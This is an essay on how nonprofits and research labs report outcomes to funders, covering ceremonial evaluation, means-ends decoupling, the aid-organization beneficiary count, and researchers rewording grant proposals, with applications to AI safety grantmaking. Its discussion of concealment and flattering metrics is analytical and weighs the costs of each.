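Every step of outcome reporting can become a formality, even when nobody behaves badly. A foundation may ask for outcomes only because foundations are expected to. It may also want one report to serve several purposes. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Foundations' Evolving Perspective of Evaluation*, foundations mostly want evaluation for accountability, assessing impact and improving performance. These aims can conflict, because a group that wants to improve has to record what went wrong, and it may not want to show that record to the people who decide whether to renew its grant.

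A group that chooses its own measure can pick the one that is easiest to count or most flattering. The employee who gathers the numbers has little reason to track down the eight graduates who didn't answer the group's email if nobody will use the result. The 75 percent figure counts only the 32 who replied. The group knows of jobs for 24 of its 40 graduates, or 60 percent, and those who didn't reply may be less likely to have one. The program officer may check that the report is complete and on time without asking how the group calculated the figure. The figure matters to the renewal only if a different one could have changed the decision. If the foundation would have renewed the grant at anything above 40 percent, and everyone expected more than that, the report could not have made a difference.

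Ceremonial evaluation is measurement and reporting done to show accountability but seldom used to make decisions. It can still do some good, because people who must account for money may spend it more carefully. But it takes time, especially for groups with many funders. One executive director quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Drowning in Data* said that every grantor wanted a different tool, format or set of criteria, and that the organization measured them all.

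Funders don't agree on what "impact" means. The same article reports that MDRC, which runs large evaluations of social programs, uses the word for the difference in outcomes between people who received a program and a control group, while the Kellogg Foundation sometimes uses it for effects on policy or on a whole community. By MDRC's definition, the training course has no reported impact, because it has no control group.

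### Power's *The Audit Society*

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor and former financial auditor, tried to explain why so much checking reveals so little about the work being checked. He wrote mainly about Britain, where audit had spread from company accounts to public services such as universities.

Auditors can rarely judge the work directly. A hospital auditor, for example, can't assess every treatment, but can check whether the hospital has a system for reviewing treatments and whether the records show that staff used it. The audit then covers documents about the work more than the work itself, so an organization can pass by keeping the right documents. Where the goals are vague, somebody also has to invent measures before the audit can begin. Power therefore argued that effectiveness is "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself"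 (quoted in *In checking, we trust*, a 1997 Times Higher Education review of his book).

Power thought audit could go wrong in two ways. An organization might set up a separate office to deal with the auditors while everyone else carried on as before, as the training course would if it hired a part-time reporting officer and changed nothing else. This is a form of buffering, which means shielding daily work from outside demands by meeting them in documents or in a separate unit. Or the values of the audit might take over the work, which Power called colonization. This would happen if the course started admitting only students who already had job offers, because they raised the placement rate.

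Britain's official assessment of university research looks more like colonization. Power argued that it encouraged academics to write more and teach less, and to publish in prestigious journals instead of writing books. Unmeasured tasks, such as organizing conferences and reviewing other people's work, lost their official value. Children's homes run by British local authorities came closer to buffering. When managers introduced an audit, staff carried it out only partially, sometimes as a ritual, and kept much of their old independence.

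*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three criticisms of the book *The Audit Society*: that it was too focused on the UK, that it did not explain how the effects of auditing persist and change, and that it "sampled on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they already show the effect in question. The last criticism matters most for grants, because a collection of audits that went wrong can't show how often audits go wrong.

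### Why nonprofits evaluate, and what they do with the results

*What does evaluation look like in practice?* (2008), a blog post, summarizes a survey that Carman and Fredericks sent to a sample of more than 300 human service nonprofits. About 90 percent did at least some evaluation, but only 46 percent made a "concerted effort" to evaluate most of what they did. In 80 percent, managers or executives gathered the data, and only two organizations in the study used outside evaluators. Nonprofits tended to see evaluation as a drain on resources, a way to promote themselves or a management tool. Only those that use it to manage their work have much reason to look for unfavorable results.

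Carman's *Understanding Evaluation in Nonprofit Organizations* (2011) examined the experiences of 31 nonprofits and found reason to doubt the assumption that managers evaluate programs to improve them.

In *Social impact measurement and non-profit organisations*, Arvidson and Lyon (2013) studied how nonprofits respond to funders' demands. They interviewed 32 nonprofits in one region of England and studied 14 of them in detail, reading their evaluation reports where they could. They also interviewed ten people and organizations that taught impact measurement. Pressure from agencies and public bodies was the most important reason for measuring, cited by 19 of the 32. But 11 of the 14 nonprofits studied in detail also used the results for purposes other than reporting and learning, such as attracting new funders and donors.

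Three of the 14 used social return on investment, which puts a financial value on a program's benefits and compares it with the cost. The group must decide which benefits to include and how much credit to take for them. Suppose a homelessness charity spends £100,000, and its clients' use of public services falls by £300,000. It can report a return of 3 to 1, but if half the fall would have happened anyway, the real return is 1.5 to 1. At one homelessness charity in the study, a consultant encouraged staff to include visits to emergency departments because financial figures were available for them.

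Another homelessness charity published its impressive return in a glossy brochure. The same evaluation included case studies based on client interviews, which showed how many agencies were involved and how hard it was to credit any one of them. The charity put those in a second report, on a web page that readers were unlikely to find without directions. A small grantmaker used the phrase "marketing with teeth" to describe quoting its headline figure in brochures and applications.

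Arvidson and Lyon call this strategic decoupling because the groups actively used their freedom to choose what to measure and publish. Others complied as little as possible, and some came to value evaluation. A manager at a children's charity first thought the required tool was a waste of paper, but later said the evaluations had changed what the charity did and how. Staff at a charity that taught cooking thought a required questionnaire was too long for clients who struggled to read, and persuaded the funders to accept another method. Such bargaining may be worth encouraging. *Why Aren't Evaluations Working and What to Do About It* (2014) cites growing evidence that evaluations are more useful when nonprofits and their stakeholders negotiate the purpose and design together.

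The English study can't show how common each response is. Arvidson and Lyon recruited only groups that already reported their social impact and were willing to discuss it, so it probably includes few groups that refused to measure anything.

According to Arvidson and Lyon, Ebrahim studied nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) and their funders and argued that NGOs' resistance to funders' demands ends up reinforcing the funders' power. For instance, an NGO might send figures mainly to keep a funder out of its daily work. The funder would then get used to receiving figures and probably ask for more.

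### What AI safety groups can count

A job training charity can find out within a year whether its clients have jobs. Research usually takes longer to judge. A new method for checking AI systems may prove useful only years later, when developers build a system that needs it, or it may never prove useful.

Several organizations can also deserve credit for the same result. AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program, lets newcomers work on a research project, and some of them go on to MATS, a more selective full-time program. Suppose a researcher entered the field through a camp, a fellowship and a first grant, and would have given up if any one of them had been missing. Each of the three organizations can truthfully report that it added one researcher to the field, so a funder that totals their reports will count three researchers instead of one.

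The hardest result to measure is a catastrophe that didn't happen. Suppose a group's work cuts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 90 to 95 percent. If someone initially thought it equally likely that the work had halved the risk or done nothing, ten years without a catastrophe would make them only about 51 percent sure that it had worked. A malaria charity, by contrast, can measure whether cases fall.

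AI safety groups tend to report papers, people trained and career moves. These counts depend a lot on how each item is defined. One list of AI Safety Camp's results contained eight papers, while an overview that also counted forum posts had about 50 items. The organizers argued that both missed the main benefit, which was that participants learned to do research and often published later.

The camp also commissioned an outside evaluation from Arb Research, a consultancy. According to one supporter of the camp, Arb mostly asked former participants what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now. Arb chose a project leader with no connection to the camp, but another person on the project had attended early camps, and one of the organizers advised reading the report with some skepticism.

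To find out what would have happened without the camp, the organizers asked Arb to interview its most successful alumni about how much it had mattered to them. Some credit it with a great deal. One former participant, who donated €5,000, thought they might well never have become a safety researcher without it. But people find it hard to know what they would otherwise have done, and successful alumni are a biased sample. Another participant regretted joining and thought they could have spent the time better by learning in other ways.

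These judgments can greatly change a program's apparent value. Suppose a camp costs $100,000 and 20 of its participants later get safety jobs. If none of them would have done so without the camp, it cost $5,000 per researcher. If only two of them needed the camp, it cost $50,000 per researcher, which may still be a good price.

### The dispute over informal assessment

A funder that can't measure results can score applications against criteria written in advance or rely on its own judgment. In 2025 the director of a Washington advocacy group complained that AI safety funders relied far too much on judgment and applied no formal criteria to most applications for AI governance work on laws and policy. The director had a grievance, since several of these funders had turned the group down and it had ceased operations, but had also spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness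 services in about 30 US counties.

Those competitions used a written scoring guide, so applicants could mostly predict their scores. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes.

The advocacy group got much less information from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy said that the group's counterfactual impact did not clear an especially high bar and expressed doubts about the group's political skills, but it gave no scores. It had published criteria for governance grants, including theory of change, track record and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them holistically, so applicants couldn't see how much each one counted. The critic thinks this lets grantmakers favor the kinds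 of work they know best without noticing. Many of them used to be researchers, and the critic believes they fund too much research and too little advocacy.

Some grantmakers think explicit targets would make things worse. One told the critic that a group judged by how many meetings it held with Congress could arrange hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. Another once liked the idea of comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the chance by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. This grantmaker later decided such estimates were very hard to get right, and that funders mostly had to make their best qualitative guess. If they guess well, they can require little reporting, which gives grantees fewer metrics to optimize for.

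The critic answers that a funder can score the quality of meetings as well as the number, and can overrule the total if it explains why. That works well for homeless shelters because the guide measures things close to the goal. A shelter that finds a way to get more people into clean beds has done what the funder wanted. A meeting with a congressional aide is several steps away from a safer world, and even an excellent one may achieve nothing. A detailed scoring guide for AI governance would hold grantees to the funder's guesses about which activities help. It could still expose bias, since outsiders could see those guesses and dispute them.

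Informal assessment also gives applicants a reason to manage how they appear to grantmakers. Kim lists questions grantmakers ask about applicants, such as how competent they are, how good their references are and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. Good work improves the answers, but so do connections to the right people, and newcomers have the fewest of these.

Expert judgment also requires experts with enough time. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work in that area, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. A grantmaker who receives only brief reports and has no time to read a group's papers may have little besides the group's reputation to judge it by.

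A funder could make its judgment easier to check without giving grantees a target. Longview Philanthropy, another AI safety funder, says it attaches quantitative predictions to the grants it recommends. If a funder kept such predictions from the grantee until the grant ended, the grantee couldn't tailor its work to them. The funder might predict a 70 percent chance that at least one AI company will use a group's safety test within two years. If it made 50 predictions at 70 percent and its judgment was sound, about 35 should come true.

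## When the promised work is done but the goal is not served

Closer monitoring can get grantees to keep their promises without bringing them nearer to their goals. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell trace this problem to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which push organizations to carry out the policies they adopt on matters from conservation to employee morale. But checks usually show whether staff followed a policy, not whether the policy did any good.

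### When to expect each kind of gap

Organizations tend not to carry out their policies when nobody evaluates them or punishes inaction. They may also lack the will or capacity to do so. Bromley and colleagues cite research by Drori and others that found developing countries less likely to implement their national science policies.

Jabbouri and colleagues summarize a study by Short and Toffel of 7,274 US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to actually comply where legal regulation was strong, but also where the threat of sanctions was lower, so threatening sanctions is not a simple way to secure compliance.

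A gap between means and ends is more likely when organizations carry out their policies and outsiders evaluate them, but the link between the policies and the goal is unclear. Charities often work under these conditions, because it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to one program. Organizations also take on activities, such as recycling, that they may do well but that have little to do with their main purpose.

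Bromley and Powell argue that when people monitor activities whose effects they can't see, organizations become more complicated, never stop reforming, and often divert resources from their core goals. Suppose the foundation asks the invented robustness lab to run a research quality system, a data security system and an outreach program. The lab does all three properly, so it needs people to manage them. Nobody can show that any of the three is useless, so the lab has no good grounds for dropping one. A few years later someone proposes a better quality system. The lab can't prove that the old one worked, so it switches, and it won't be able to prove that the new one works either.

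If each of the lab's eight people spends half a day a week on these systems, the lab loses the equivalent of 0.8 researchers, or a tenth of its staff time. The systems would still be worth that time if they made the remaining work at least 11 percent more valuable, but the lab has no way to find out whether they do.

In a qualitative study of academics in Ukraine, reviewed by Jabbouri and colleagues, Hladchenko and Westerheijden also found that a gap between means and ends in national policy passed down through universities to individual academics. The gap diverted a significant amount of their intellectual effort and left them with conflicting ideas of what their job was.

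### An aid organization that counted beneficiaries

Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, describe an aid organization whose work came to center on a figure meant for donors. They followed the organization over time and call it by the pseudonym TDO. It had a head office in Britain and an office in Asia, and worked on energy, food, water, climate change and poverty in Southeast Asia. The researchers spoke several times with the UK director and also draw on comments from the Asia director and an evaluation by outside consultants.

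People in donor countries had become more concerned about how charities managed aid money. The head office responded by counting beneficiaries, the people its projects reached each year, across the whole organization. It considered the figure essential for attracting donations and grants.

In Asia, staff reorganized their work around counting beneficiaries. They had been good at developing small pilot projects suited to local conditions, but now they mostly copied existing projects, which according to the consultants added a few thousand beneficiaries. Projects whose results were hard to count largely disappeared. Staff also avoided advocacy, because its beneficiaries are hard to count and its effects usually appear only after the planning period ends.

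Ramoglou and colleagues say that counting toilets replaced the goal of improving health. The number of toilets rose, with hardly any evidence that people became healthier. They give no health figures with this claim, so it works better as an illustration than as a measured result. But the director for Asia said, "In the books it's a success story. But for us it's a failure".

The UK director, who had introduced the count, told the researchers he never meant it to guide the work. He wanted to show supporters how much the organization was doing, and knew the figure could not measure the value of staff's work in the field. He complained that counting "has led some people to feel that that's the most important thing!"

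Ramoglou and colleagues think that what happened in Asia was partly an accident. Most researchers would blame outside pressure, since people have trusted organizations less and audited them more since the 1970s. But Ramoglou and colleagues argue that managers and officials often promote a practice while expecting others to adopt it only for show, without saying so. A manager who says "we must do well on this metric" may believe in the metric, may not care what happens next, may doubt the metric but want staff to follow it anyway, or may expect them to produce the number and otherwise carry on as before. Staff who share the manager's background can usually guess which. The staff in Asia apparently guessed wrong. The researchers' earlier paper on the case is *The accidental implementation of an institutional ritual* (2018).

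This explanation depends heavily on what the UK director said afterward, when he had a reason to distance himself from a system that had done harm. The staff's reading was also understandable, since an office with low numbers could reasonably worry about its budget if the organization needed the figure to raise money.

Ramoglou and colleagues recommend that managers tell staff openly why a practice exists and how seriously to take it. That might have saved the pilot projects, although a memo telling staff not to take the figures seriously would embarrass the organization if a donor read it. The head office could have avoided this problem by telling both donors and staff that the count showed how many people the organization worked with, not how much it helped them.

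### Why stricter rules can miss the goal

A single number caused the trouble in the aid organization. In *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) argues more generally that the methods that get people to comply can also stop them from reaching the goal. The main example is voluntary sustainability standards, such as the rules a farm must meet to sell its coffee as fair trade.

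In what Wijen calls an opaque field, causes are hard to separate, people use many different methods, and outsiders can't easily see what anyone is doing. Some participants will cheat and others won't know how to comply. Standard setters therefore write specific rules that apply to everyone, reward those who follow them, punish those who don't, and teach the same best practices to all.

All of this makes compliance more likely, but it is poorly suited to a field where many causes interact and conditions vary from place to place. A rule that solves one problem may create another. Many standards ban child labor, for instance, but small farmers told critics of Fairtrade that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and the children's chances of going to school. Strict rules also prevent people from using better methods that the rule makers did not think of.

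Wijen names academia among the opaque fields, and the argument applies easily to research grants. Suppose a foundation makes 100 grants with fixed milestones. Ninety groups do the promised work, and 20 percent of their projects prove useful, which makes 18. With looser terms, only 60 groups make a serious effort, but they can drop a bad idea in the fourth month and try another. If that raises their success rate to 40 percent, the foundation gets 24 useful projects. If it raises the rate only to 25 percent, the foundation gets 15 and would have done better with fixed milestones. The break-even rate is 30 percent. Loose terms therefore make most sense when researchers learn a lot during the project, and little sense for a routine survey.

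Wijen thinks that rule makers can soften the trade-off but not remove it. They can look for side effects before they write a rule. In a very poor region, limiting children's working hours and requiring employers to provide schooling might work better than a ban on child labor. Rule makers can also combine a few universal principles with rules for particular settings. They can admit only applicants who share the goal and keep training them in it, which allows simpler rules. A foundation that relies on selection and then gives grantees a lot of freedom does something similar.

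Wijen's paper is theoretical and illustrates the trade-off with examples but doesn't measure it. Some of the studies it cites found that sustainability standards bring benefits, while others found little or no effect. The trade-off should also be weaker where results are easy to see. In athletics, for example, strict drug testing need not interfere with fair competition.

### Why such practices persist, and how much evidence there is

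Dick's *From Rational Myth to Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?* (2015) examines the British police service's disappointing adoption of part-time working. It attributes the persistence of gaps between practices and their goals to the "latent functions" of carrying out a policy. In sociology, a latent function is an effect that people neither intend nor recognize but that helps keep a practice going. For example, the invented lab's quarterly reviews might do nothing about catastrophic risk but survive because they are the only time junior researchers get to talk to the director.

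People may also continue a practice they know is of little use. Jabbouri and colleagues note that evaluation and accounting systems can require an activity whether or not it makes the organization more effective. In the aid organization, the director for Asia could see that the projects were failing, but they were still rewarded for their number of beneficiaries.

Research on this is fairly thin. Jabbouri and colleagues searched a business research database for articles on decoupling published between 2000 and 2021. They found 219 and kept 60, but three of those are repeats, which leaves 57. They class 31 of these as studies of organizations that adopt policies without carrying them out. Only 14 are listed solely under means-ends decoupling, and the other 12 deal with the shift from one kind to the other. Many studies of decoupling concern sustainability and corporate responsibility, and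 few look at research. Bromley and Powell's claim that means-ends decoupling is now the more common kind also rests on a review of earlier work, and nobody seems to have counted how many organizations have each kind.

### Failures, bets and proxies

Organizations that do the promised work without serving their goal would be difficult to count. If nobody knows what achieves a goal, an observer can't easily tell whether an organization's activities have become detached from it.

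In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, a reply to Wijen, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) argue for dropping the term "means-ends decoupling". They argue that adopting a policy for show is a way of keeping outsiders' approval, while using a method that doesn't work is a technical problem of design and performance, so using one term for both causes confusion. They also point out that people often choose goals to suit the means they already have, which leaves no fixed goal for the means to become decoupled from.

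The two problems need different remedies, but a funder has reason to care about both. Dated copies of a group's plans can also help the funder notice when the group's goals have changed. The larger difficulty is that "little or no known link" to a goal can describe a method known to have failed, a method nobody has tested, or a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to observe.

One of the few studies of a research organization, by Jabbouri and others in 2019, followed a research and development consortium that put substantial resources into a joint project but missed its goal. Missing a goal once doesn't prove that the method was bad. If 20 labs each make a well-chosen attempt with a 5 percent chance of success, there is about a 36 percent chance that all of them fail. The term decoupling would fit if the partners had learned that their way of working could not reach the goal and then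 ran the next project the same way.

A lab that set out in 1990 to build Drexler's molecular machines would have been making an untested bet, with an argument for its approach but no results. Skeptics could have said that the argument was bad or that the link between the lab's work and its goal was unproven, but they could not have pointed to an observed gap between the work and the goal. The 49 Bay Area nonprofits that made planning routine are in a similar position, because nobody measured whether planning helped their clients. Much AI safety research may also be in this position.

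A proxy is a measure used in place of a goal. A vaccine lab may measure antibodies instead of waiting years to count infections, which is reasonable if earlier trials showed that people with more antibodies fell ill less often. But a proxy can stop indicating progress toward the goal once people focus on improving the proxy itself. Ramoglou and colleagues cite several studies of universities where a fixation on metrics and rankings distracted from research and teaching.

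The number of toilets built can also be a reasonable proxy for health, if people use the toilets and someone maintains them. A lack of evidence that health improved doesn't prove that it stayed the same, so it isn't certain that the toilets failed. But the aid organization could have compared illness in villages with and without new toilets. If an organization could check its proxy at modest cost but keeps counting without doing so, an observer can fairly criticize it without knowing what would have achieved the goal.

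## Rewording as protection for researchers

The aid office in Asia that reorganized its work around counting beneficiaries might have done more good if staff had just sent head office a figure each year and kept up their pilot projects. Ramoglou and colleagues argue that an organization sometimes has to keep its daily work separate from an official policy so that the work can keep serving its goal. Documents that don't match the work can then protect it, and some researchers see their grant proposals this way.

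### The case for a gap

Researchers usually know more than their funders about which experiments are likely to work. The director of the invented robustness lab has seen hundreds of experiments fail, while the program officer has read summaries of a few that succeeded. If they disagree about the next experiment, the director is probably right about whether it will produce a clear result. But a program officer who reads proposals from 50 labs may be the better judge of whether that result would matter.

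Funders can also change priorities faster than researchers can redirect their work. Suppose the lab's program takes eight years and the foundation announces a new theme every two years, making three new themes before the program ends. If the lab changed direction each time and spent six months learning the new subject, it would lose a year and a half and never work on anything for more than two years. Rewriting its documents for all three themes would take perhaps three weeks in total.

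Bender (2026) describes "AI winters", periods when funding was scarce after AI researchers had promised too much. In the later winters, some researchers continued their work but called it machine learning or informatics.

Companies also protect some of their work from outside shocks. In 1967 the sociologist James Thompson argued that an organization needs stability to be efficient but has to adapt to the outside world to be effective. His solution was buffering, in which specialists in purchasing, law or marketing absorb shocks so that the assembly line can keep running. *Organizational Buffering* (Lynn, 2005) reviews the research that followed. Some leading companies seem to have failed when their industries changed suddenly because they had tied themselves too closely to their existing customers. A lab that follows every call for proposals from its foundation could make the same mistake.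 But Lynn also cites a study by Nohria and Gulati, who found that too little or too much slack (spare resources) hurts innovation.

### Buffering and its alternatives

Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) sorts organizations' responses to outside pressure into five kinds, from most compliant to most resistant.

| Response | Tactics | What the invented lab might do |
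|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Following habit, imitating others, complying | Switch to the research the foundation wants |
| Compromise | Balancing demands, meeting them in part, bargaining | Offer to spend a third of its time on the new topic |
| Avoidance | Concealing, buffering, escaping | Give one employee all the foundation's paperwork, or find another funder |
| Defiance | Dismissing, challenging, attacking | Publish an essay against the foundation's priorities |
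| Manipulation | Co-opting, influencing, controlling | Persuade the foundation to name robustness in its next call |

Oliver's scheme distinguishes buffering, which limits how much outsiders see of a group's work, from concealment, which makes the group appear to have complied. Rewording can do either, but a lab that promises nothing new and accurately explains why its existing work matters has arguably done neither and simply complied with a request.

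Oliver expected organizations to resist a demand less when they depend heavily on whoever makes it, and more when it conflicts with their own goals. A lab with one funder and firm ideas about its research meets both conditions, which makes quiet avoidance attractive.

*Keeping body and soul together* (Elbers and Arts, 2011) examines how 41 nongovernmental organizations in India and Ghana, most of them dependent on foreign donors, shield their work in practice. The organizations had many strategies for dealing with harmful donor conditions, so they were not powerless, but some strategies were available only to certain groups. Elbers and Arts warn in particular about groups that create a "paper reality" by manipulating what donors perceive.

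Organizations can also resist a donor openly instead of rewording their work. AbouAssi (2020), in *Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors*, followed four organizations whose donors had revised their priorities. They responded in different ways, including by suspending the relationship. That requires other income or large savings, so the groups with the most reason to shield their work quietly are often the ones that can't afford to leave.

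### American physics after 1945

The best-known debate about whether researchers can take a funder's money and stay independent concerns American physics after the Second World War. Physicists had helped build radar and the atomic bomb, and the armed services wanted to maintain ties with them. The Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, paid for much university physics and let researchers propose much of it themselves. A physicist who wanted to study molecules could justify the work to the Navy by saying it might improve radar. Many physicists believed they were using military money to do science they would have chosen anyway.

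The historian Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that physicists funded by the military were fooling themselves about their independence. They felt free because nobody gave them orders, but military money had turned the field as a whole toward techniques and devices that the military could use. His evidence came from budgets, which show how much research the defense agencies paid for, and from the subjects that grew, such as atomic clocks and masers (microwave amplifiers that led to the laser). He gave little weight to the physicists' own sense of freedom, since people can adapt to incentives without noticing.

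Charles Townes, who led the team that built the first maser, thought of the design in 1951 while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy advisory committee on very short radio waves. The Navy hoped such waves would have military uses, and Townes wanted to use them to study molecules. A proposal that mentioned only one of these purposes would still have been accurate.

In *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles disputed Forman's conclusion. He argued that we can't say the military diverted physics without knowing the course it would otherwise have taken, and that there is no "true" physics to compare it with. Drawing on the history of defense policy and research spending, he saw physicists as partners who had helped to build the system that paid them. Defense and atomic energy money also supported fundamental research with no obvious use in weapons, which doesn't fit a simple story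 of diversion.

Forman's evidence shows that physics grew in the areas the military funded. But wartime radar work had also left physicists with new skills and surplus microwave equipment, so some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. Kevles is right that physics has no natural course, but we can still ask what the same physicists would have studied if a civilian agency had offered them the same amount. Countries or fields that received less military money would give a rough comparison.

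A field can also change direction without any physicist changing subject. Suppose 100 physicists apply for grants, half to work on microwaves and half on other subjects, and the military funds 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Thirty microwave projects and ten others go ahead, so microwaves account for half of the applications but three-quarters of the funded work. All 40 funded physicists are doing what they wanted to do, and would honestly say that the military had never interfered. Flexible wording doesn't protect researchers from this kind of selection unless it also gets the other projects funded.

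### A shared vocabulary in defense-funded AI

Military and intelligence agencies also funded much of early AI research, according to Bender. One result was Shakey, a robot that rolled around a few rooms pushing blocks at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. The team's early reports to its military sponsor were titled *Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance*.

A computer scientist who earned a PhD at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988, and later became a social scientist, described such an arrangement in 1997. For more than 20 years, the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, and other military funders gave the main AI labs remarkably little detailed direction. Broad topics such as planning, learning and vision served as a kind of boundary between the labs and their funders. Researchers could work on these topics with a sense of independence,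 and the agencies could easily explain why the military needed machines that plan.

The word "planning" could serve both purposes because it had its ordinary meaning outside the lab, while to AI researchers it also meant a family of techniques in which a program works out a series of steps and then carries them out. The account describes this vagueness as strategic but not consciously deceptive. It also rejects the idea that AI's founders simply tailored their work to military demands. Many had come out of wartime research and already shared much of the military's outlook, so selection may explain part of the match between their words and their work.

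The former student's funding shows how much freedom a funder with military aims could give. For five years it came from the Hertz Foundation, whose founder left his fortune to support military research. Scientists connected with nuclear weapons and missile defense largely ran the fellowship program. They required fellows to attend some luncheon speeches by the physicist Edward Teller, but they also knowingly funded several students who opposed militarism. They told students that they hoped to strengthen the country's research broadly. While on this funding, and later on ARPA's, the student spent many months reading philosophy and literary theory alongside technical work. No false documents were necessary, because the foundation had chosen to be generous.

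But the field's vocabulary also limited the researchers who used it. AI researchers used "planning" so broadly that they could hardly make sense of the suggestion that people don't run their lives by making plans. The former student blamed this mainly on the field's own habits, so it isn't evidence that writing for funders narrows researchers' thinking.

In 1969, Congress made it harder to leave a project's military purpose vague. The Mansfield Amendment barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function or operation. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but researchers and program managers had learned that they might have to defend each project by its military use. The Pentagon reviewed its existing projects and reported that the great majority passed. Either nearly all of the research was already relevant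 to the military, or it was easy to describe a project as relevant.

The pressure went beyond paperwork. George Heilmeier, who became ARPA's director in 1975, pressed AI researchers on whether a computer could pick out Morse code in noise or help interpret sonar. It is unclear how much of this came from the amendment and how much from Heilmeier's own views. The effect was also uneven, since the MIT account describes students who still had wide latitude in later years.

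Vague wording can protect researchers from their own doubts as well as from their funders. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined the Defense Department's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those addressed to AI researchers. They argue that calls for "basic research" still enlist scientists in military aims, and that the label helps them avoid asking what their work is for. If they are right, a researcher who thinks the military purpose exists only in the proposal's wording may misunderstand the work.

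### The NIH "hit list" of 2003

In 2003, NIH-funded scientists reworded descriptions of their research to hide it from politicians and activists. That July, Representative Patrick Toomey proposed an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behavior. The House rejected it by two votes. In October, Republican members of Congress asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of ten grants. The next day a committee staffer sent the NIH the wrong document, which listed more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had compiled the list.

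Representative Henry Waxman called the list of grants a "hit list" and "scientific McCarthyism", according to Relias Media's *Government prevention research 'hit list' draws protests from scientists*. Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on it. The review found all the studies scientifically sound, and no one lost funding.

Kempner surveyed the scientists about three years later. Of the 82 who answered, 51 percent said they now removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of their NIH proposals. The words included "gay", "AIDS", "needle-exchange" and "sex workers". One scientist explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Even if none of the 80 who didn't answer had removed any, the share would still be about a quarter.

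Most of the scientists assumed that the coalition had found their grants by searching the NIH's public database for keywords, so removing those keywords was a sensible precaution. NIH project officers had often recommended these edits, but the scientists made them by choice, unlike the grantees whom the NIH told to remove diversity language in 2025.

Rewording did not protect all the research. Another 7 percent of the scientists had recast their studies to make them less sensitive, for instance by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. Seventeen percent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four scientists changed careers because of the controversy, including one who left academic research. By contrast, about 10 percent said they felt pride when they learned they were on the list.

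Nobody knows whether the edits worked. Kempner had no comparison group of scientists who kept the words in, and critics in Congress may have lost interest for other reasons. But the edits made it harder to find out what the government was funding. Kempner could not use keyword searches to check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen, because the scientists had removed the keywords.

### Who pays for the protection

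A foundation that receives good reports from ten reworded projects may conclude that its call changed the direction of the field, and issue another like it. If the call was a bad idea, the researchers who knew that have hidden the evidence. They may also lead the foundation to expect too much. When researchers raised funders' expectations too high before the AI winters, those who had made only modest claims presumably lost funding too.

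Rewording also hurts applicants who describe their work plainly. Suppose 40 equally good labs compete for ten grants, which gives each a one in four chance. If half of them reword their proposals and this makes them twice as likely to win as the others, their chance rises to one in three, while the others' chance falls to one in six. The funder gains nothing, since the labs are equally good.

Junior staff can lose years by taking a lab's stated mission literally. A graduate student might join the invented lab because its website mentions catastrophic risk, then spend four years on experiments the director planned before writing that sentence. Senior staff know which of the lab's statements to take literally. Ramoglou and colleagues think newcomers usually learn this by watching senior staff say one thing and do another, without anyone explaining it. But a student who hasn't yet learned it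 could choose a thesis topic based on the first page.

Rewording also protects weak programs. Suppose a foundation has 100 grantees, 30 of which have promising programs, and all of them can hide what they do. The foundation renews everyone and ends up with 30 promising programs. If it could see the work and judged each program correctly 80 percent of the time, it would keep 24 of the promising programs and drop 62 programs in all. Replacing those 62 with a similar mix of grantees would add about 19 promising programs, for a total of 43.

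The result depends on how good the foundation's judgment is. If it is right only half the time, it loses 15 promising programs and gains 15, so the disruption achieves nothing. If it is right 40 percent of the time, perhaps because it distrusts unfamiliar ideas, the total falls to about 26, and the grantees would have served the foundation's goal better by hiding their actual work. Researchers who shield their work are therefore betting that their funder is right less than half the time, or so little more than half that acting on its judgment isn't worth the disruption. Some of them are surely right, but a director whose program has stopped producing results has the same reason to believe that the funder's judgment is poor.

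### Whether funders know

Some funders, or at least some of their employees, seem to know about the gap between stated aims and actual work and allow it. The clearest evidence is that NIH project officers advised researchers on which words to avoid. The officers knew what the studies were about and were helping to hide them from people outside the agency. The officers who ran the Hertz fellowships also knew that some of their students opposed militarism.

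Program staff often have the discretion to do this. Elbers and Schulpen studied three northern aid agencies and found that each set the rules for its partners without their agreement. But some rules were informal and therefore more flexible. The leeway these gave partners depended on the partners' negotiating skill and on the project officer who interpreted the rules.

Funders may also have their own reasons not to look closely. An essay published by E-International Relations points out that funders' reputations depend on positive assessments of the work they pay for. If a program officer reports that half the grantees ignored the foundation's theme, the report also reflects badly on the officer's choice of grantees.

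Ramoglou and colleagues suggest a more generous motive. A manager may want to protect an organization from a requirement they think is harmful, but can't say so without looking unprofessional. This is a theory with one main case, the aid organization, so it is unclear how often it happens.

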